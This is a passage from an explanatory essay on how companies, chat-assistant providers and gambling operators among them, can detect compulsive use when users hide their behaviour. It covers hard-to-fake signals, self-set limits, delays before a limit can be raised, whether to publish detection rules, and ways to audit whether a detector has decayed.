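Lowering the trigger from two hours to one adds three times as much burden as lowering it from three to two, but exposes no wider a range of compelled users. Milli and colleagues argue that most institutions should choose a rule between the two extremes, depending on the consequences of a mistake. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that this gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

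The theorem assumes that people need more effort the further they move towards looking wholehearted. But a second account hides any amount of use for the same effort, so a stricter trigger then adds burden without catching anyone new. The theorem also compares only rules that use the same data, so a company may be able to reduce both errors and burden by finding a better signal.

### Signals that are hard to fake

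A user won't fake a sign if faking it takes more effort than avoiding the friction is worth to him, even if he knows exactly how the company uses the sign. A typed assurance takes almost no effort, so it is easy to fake.

Biological tests hold up better. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* describes a savings account for smokers that the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested in the Philippines. Smokers got their money back after six months only if they passed a nicotine test. Those offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, although only 11 per cent of them opened one. Because smokers could pass by abstaining just before the test, the researchers also held surprise tests after a year, and the difference persisted.

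The closest thing to a laboratory test for unwanted late-night conversations is a long record of behaviour, such as six months in which a man's use ends by midnight. He can easily fake that record if he has another assistant to switch to, but otherwise he can produce it only by stopping at midnight, which is what the friction was for.

A company can also look for a rule that leaves few people with a reason to fake anything. Suppose that wholehearted users all stay below three hours, compelled users all exceed six, and nobody will hide more than two. A trigger at three and a half hours then affects no wholehearted user, and no compelled user will hide enough to get under it. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents algorithms that search for the rule with the widest gap between the two groups, and proves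 that under its assumptions people will manipulate their features only a limited number of times. But the algorithms require such a gap, and they must be given each person's true label right after the decision. Hours of use probably have no such gap, and a company may never learn who was compelled.

### Limits that users set for themselves

A limit the user sets in advance gives the company a record of what he intended. It barely burdens users who are content with their use, because they can decline to set one or choose one they will never reach.

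Limits seem to work better when they are binding. In *Setting a hard (versus soft) monetary limit decreases expenditure*, Wohl, Davis and Tabri (2024) studied a scheme in Ontario that let gamblers choose whether reaching their limit would stop play (a hard lock) or allow them to continue (a soft lock). Those who chose a hard lock spent less, lost less per visit and played for fewer minutes. Those who chose a soft lock reduced their spending by less and visited more often. However, the players who chose a hard lock may already have been more determined to cut down.

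*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports a less encouraging result from a randomised trial, which followed 4,328 online slots players in Finland for 90 days after they registered. The operator prompted one group to set a deposit limit at registration, another just before their first deposit and a third just after it. A fourth group received no prompt. Many more people set a limit when prompted. The share was 45 per cent among those prompted at registration and 6.5 per cent among those never prompted. But the prompted customers lost about as much money as the others, even among the most active tenth. Across all four groups, about a third of those who set a limit later raised or removed it, even though each change took seven days to take effect.

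The trial also shows that a signal's meaning can change even when nobody is hiding anything. Among customers who were never prompted, those who set a limit lost more than those who didn't, so setting one was a sign of heavy gambling. Among customers prompted at registration or before their first deposit, those who set a limit and kept it lost less than those who set none. The prompt had brought in many light gamblers who would not have looked for the setting. An operator that treated every limit as a warning sign would have had to drop that rule as soon as it introduced the prompt. Raising or removing a limit was a more reliable sign, since people who did so lost more than other limit-setters in every group.

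Few people set limits unless someone asks them to. Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury (2021), in *Patterns and Correlates of Consumer Protection Tool Use*, examined 39,853 customers of six Australian betting sites and found that 15.8 per cent had used a deposit limit during the year. Heirene and Wohl (2025) put the usual uptake of voluntary tools at 1 to 17 per cent. They consider the evidence that limits work robust. Limits can work for people who want them even if prompting everyone to set one changes little.

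### A delay before the limit loosens

Under the British Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*, a customer can lower a deposit limit immediately, but must wait 24 hours to raise it and then confirm that he still wants the change.

Ainslie's formula shows why a delay could help. At midnight, the man with the assistant values the conversation at 6 and being rested in the morning at 5, so he would lift his limit if the change took effect at once. If it takes effect a day later, he is choosing between the next night's conversation, which he now values at 1.5, and being rested the morning after, which he values at 2, so he leaves the limit alone. On these figures, any delay longer than four hours is enough.

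Stronger temptations need longer delays. If the conversation were worth 8 at the time, a 24-hour delay would leave him undecided. A seven-day delay would work for values up to about 9.6. If the conversation were worth more than 10, he would prefer it to the morning however far ahead he decided, and in that sense he would be wholehearted. The delay would then make him wait once before he got the limit he wants.

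The confirmation is less well designed, because a 24-hour wait ends at the same time of day it began. A man who asks for a higher limit in a weak moment at midnight can be asked to confirm it the next midnight, when he may be just as weak. If the service held the request for 36 hours, it would ask him at noon.

The rule took effect in October 2025. Some respondents wanted a delay longer than 24 hours, but the Gambling Commission replied in its *Autumn 2023 consultation* response that a much longer one might lead customers to avoid setting limits or to remove them altogether. After respondents pointed out a gap, the Commission also extended the delay to other changes that would effectively raise a limit.

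*Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 European countries and found waits ranging from 24 hours to the seven days required in Italy and Germany. In the United States, Underdog Fantasy's *How long do I have to wait* lists waits of 1, 7 or 30 days, depending on the type of limit, and 90 days in nine states. These differences would allow a useful comparison, but Marionneau and colleagues found little research evaluating any of the schemes.

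Gamblers report mixed experiences with delays. In the interviews for *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, one person in treatment said a limit had stopped him chasing losses because he couldn't get more money into his account. Another had repeatedly waited three weeks and then set whatever limit he liked. A delay probably works well against an impulse that passes overnight, but poorly against an urge that returns every evening.

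Staff can also undo a delay. *What do they say they are doing?*, a study of Swedish operators' plans for protecting customers, found that operators often let customers exceed a limit if the customers confirmed they could manage the increase. Such a confirmation is easier to fake than the patience to wait out a delay.

### Asking at a calm moment

The Swedish operators ask their question when the customer most wants to say yes. According to the University of Guelph's *“Know your limit, play within it,” gamblers are often advised*, many regular gamblers ignore their own limits on stressful days full of other temptations, including people who believe they have strong self-discipline elsewhere.

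A company could instead ask at noon on a Sunday and show the user his hours for the past week. A compulsive user who wants no friction at one in the morning may, at noon, want about as much as the company would choose for him. In Crawford and Sobel's model, that agreement gives him a reason to answer truthfully.

The answers are more useful when the company collects several. If a man says at noon in January, February and March that he wants to stop at midnight, and he is still typing at three, it would be hard to argue that he endorses the habit. If he says each time that the late conversations are worth the lost sleep, the company has a fairly good reason to believe him. A change in his answer is ambiguous, but the company can ask him about that change.

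The question takes a wholehearted user less than a minute a month and lets the shift worker explain himself. It stops working if the company uses the answers to impose friction that users didn't ask for, because people would soon learn to give the convenient answer at noon as well. Letting the answer set the user's own limit is safer because it gives him a reason to be accurate. Some people will ignore the question, and they may be the ones who need help most.

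### Friction too mild to evade

If friction is mild enough, nobody has a reason to hide signs of compulsive use, so those signs stay reliable and wholehearted users lose little. But the friction also has to help compulsive users.

In the earlier example where compelled users evaded most, only 32 of the 80 users the service had flagged stayed visible. Even if a block helped all 32, a reminder that nobody evaded would do as well by helping 40 per cent of the 80.

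Reminders are unlikely to be very effective. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review, describes an Australian study in which only 0.71 per cent of customers who received a message about deposit limits went on to set one, compared with 0.08 per cent of those who received none. In *‘Out of sight, out of mind’*, a focus-group study, a German gambler described a compulsory five-minute break after each hour of play as time to go to the toilet or get something to eat. Participants were more positive about a 24-hour ban that they could impose on themselves, which one called an emergency brake.

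An operator can also keep friction rare by setting a very high threshold for it. Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008), in *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, found that only 160 of 47,000 customers of the betting company bwin exceeded its deposit limits in two years. The limits therefore inconvenienced very few people who were happy with their gambling, but they can't have protected many compulsive gamblers either. Customers who did exceed the limits gambled slightly more unfavourably afterwards.

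Mild friction can still help some users when others evade it. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling, an independent group, supported a ban on gambling with credit cards in its 2019 advice to the Gambling Commission. It said some customers could get round the ban, but the added friction might still help many others. Mild friction also leaves the company with accurate data for deciding which customers to phone.

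### Giving people their own data

If a company shows a user his own record and draws no conclusion from it, he has no incentive to hide his use. The man with the assistant could see that he stayed on past midnight on 22 nights last month, after twice saying he would stop. Nothing happens to him as a result, so he gains nothing by moving some of those nights to another account.

Heirene and colleagues cite a survey of 564 Australian online bettors in which 88.4 per cent said they had used activity statements, 24.5 per cent had used deposit limits and 8.1 per cent had taken a timeout. For other tools, self-reported use has been much higher than the use operators record. Still, people seem more willing to look at a statement than to restrict themselves. The British standards now require operators to prompt active customers at least every six months to review their account information, and to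 let them choose more frequent reminders.

A user can also add up his own activity across several services, which no one else can do without pooling data about him. His own record therefore partly addresses splitting, without the privacy problems of linking accounts. It doesn't help someone who already knows the total and can't stop, or someone who would rather not look.

### Whether to publish the rules

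Gambling operators generally treat their detection methods as commercial property. The Advisory Board recommended that the Gambling Commission make them publish both how they detect harmful play and what they do when they find it. It argued that publication would let operators learn from one another and would show which methods were effective and defensible. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes in these methods. The Board worried, for example, that many operators built their algorithms to recognise customers who go on to self-exclude, although harm affects a much wider group.

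The case for secrecy is that if a threshold of £1,000 a day is published, compulsive gamblers will know that £990 won't trigger it. Companies may also invest less in their detectors if competitors can copy them.

But people work out hidden rules from their effects. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, cite research on ride-share drivers who realised that fares surged when few drivers were available. Some logged off together, waited for the price to rise and came back. They had a strong financial motive and could share what they learned, as users of chat assistants do on Reddit. Secrecy therefore probably works best against people who get little feedback or have nobody to ask, and some of those are wholehearted users who set off the detector by accident.

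Secrecy also prevents people from contesting a decision. A shift worker who doesn't know that his hours set off the friction can't explain them. Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues add in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) that an explanation lets gamblers think about the behaviour that raised their risk, which may do more good than a bare warning.

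A company can disclose some parts of its detection method and keep others private. It loses little by disclosing that it uses signals that are hard to fake, such as credit records, because knowing about them doesn't make them easier to change. It has a better reason to keep exact thresholds and trigger words private, provided it tells each flagged user what kind of behaviour led to the flag and lets them challenge it. It can give the full method to a regulator or independent researchers, though users must then trust those outsiders to find the faults.

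### Which side adapts faster

Zrnic and colleagues show that whether the company or its users lead depends on how quickly each adapts to the other. Most models of gaming assume that the company leads by announcing a rule and users respond to it. This is in effect what happens when the company changes its rule rarely, because users adapt fully to each version. If the company updates its rule much faster than users change their habits, users learn that the rule will react to whatever they do, so they lead and the company follows.

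Zrnic and colleagues prove that in two standard prediction problems, both the company and its users do at least as well when users lead as when the company leads, and sometimes better.

In the simpler of the two, the company predicts an outcome by multiplying a score by a weight, and users want a high prediction. The right weight is 1 if nobody games the score. Suppose users can inflate their scores by up to 2. Under a rule that stays fixed, any positive weight rewards them for inflating by the full 2. The company expects this and sets the weight at 0.2, so inflating raises a user's prediction by 2 × 0.2, or 0.4.

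Now suppose the company re-estimates the weight almost at once. If users inflate by 2, the weight drops to 0.2 and they again gain 0.4. If they inflate by only 1, the score remains more informative, so the weight settles at 0.5 and they gain 0.5. They therefore inflate by 1, which also reduces the company's avoidable prediction error from 0.4 to 0.25. If users could inflate by no more than 1 in the first place, faster re-estimation would make no difference.

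This result favours a detector that updates faster than its users adapt, but it may not apply to compulsive use. The model treats users as a group whose combined behaviour changes the weight. One person who holds back barely affects a detector trained on millions of others, so he has no reason to hold back unless the rest do too. In the earlier retraining example, users reacted only to the current trigger, and constant updating left the company stuck with a poor rule.

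The company also needs to learn quickly which users were compulsive. A spam filter's operator can learn within hours whether a message was spam, but a follow-up interview about someone's habits may take months. A company that updates its detector every night without this confirmation would be adjusting to behavior that users can fake. Most compulsion detectors are probably slow to adapt, whatever their owners intend, so companies should choose each rule with users' likely response in mind.

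### Finding out whether a detector has decayed

A company that acts on every flag can't observe what flagged users would have done otherwise. It could find out by choosing some users at random and giving them no friction, whatever they do. These users have less reason to hide signs of compulsive use, although some will have heard about the friction from others.

Suppose a sign's likelihood ratio was 8 at launch and a year later is 4 among users who receive friction. If it is still 8 in the comparison group, the friction probably caused the decline. If it has fallen to 4 there too, the cause is more likely a change in the product or its customers, and making the rule harder to game won't help.

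To calculate either ratio, the company has to know who is compelled. It could survey a sample of both groups, preferably through independent researchers who promise not to pass on individual answers. Ghaharian and colleagues consider questionnaires a more reliable measure of gambling risk than self-exclusion, which people choose for many reasons, but they warn of bias, particularly when the operator asks the questions. A survey also covers gambling with other companies, which helps detect displacement but makes the answers harder to match to one operator's records.

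The survey needs a fairly large sample. If 5 per cent of users are compelled and 80 per cent of them show the sign, it takes about 250 compelled respondents to measure that 80 per cent share to within five percentage points. Finding that many takes about 5,000 completed surveys in the comparison group alone, which requires 25,000 invitations if one person in five replies.

Some people in that group will go without help they would otherwise have received. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, a Swedish study, reports that 11 per cent of the at-risk customers whom the operator contacted by phone then excluded themselves, compared with 8 per cent of a control group. If the calls caused the difference, a comparison group of 1,000 such customers would contain about 30 who would have excluded themselves if the operator had called them.

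An experiment on a mild prompt raises fewer ethical concerns. The ethics committee that reviewed the Finnish trial didn't require extra written consent, because a single prompt to set a voluntary limit was not invasive and the researchers collected no sensitive personal data. That reasoning wouldn't apply to doing nothing after someone shows strong signs of harm. In Britain, doing nothing would probably also breach the operator's licence, which requires a response to those signs.

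A company can reduce the experiment's ethical problems by using only its mildest friction and excluding anyone who mentions suicide or asks for help. It could also delay the friction by a random number of days instead of withholding it, or compare two kinds of help. These designs reveal less about how users behave when being flagged has no consequences. But never testing has ethical problems too, because the company may go on for years inconveniencing wholehearted users with a detector that no longer finds the compelled ones.

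Shared benchmarks would let outsiders compare detectors. Ghaharian and colleagues note that gambling companies advertise accuracy rates of 80, 87 or more than 90 per cent, which mean little unless readers know how many customers had a problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 100 were compulsive users, and the detector correctly classified 80 of them and 810 of the other 900. Its accuracy was therefore 89 per cent, lower than the 90 per cent that a detector would achieve by flagging nobody.

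One proposal is a shared collection of gambling records in which each player is already labelled, for example with a questionnaire score, along with set tasks and agreed measures. One task might be to predict from a player's first week whether he will be at risk six months later. Companies could take part without publishing their methods, which would address some of their commercial reasons for secrecy. They could submit only their predictions, or give the organisers a sealed program to run on unseen data.

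Old records can't show how people will react to a new detector. The players in those records were responding to whatever rules their operator used at the time, if they knew of any. A detector could therefore score well on old records by relying on a sign that people will learn to hide within a month. Ghaharian and colleagues want regularly updated data because products, regulation and players' behaviour change. Updates would also help with this problem, but only if some of the new labels come from surveys that reach people the detectors missed.
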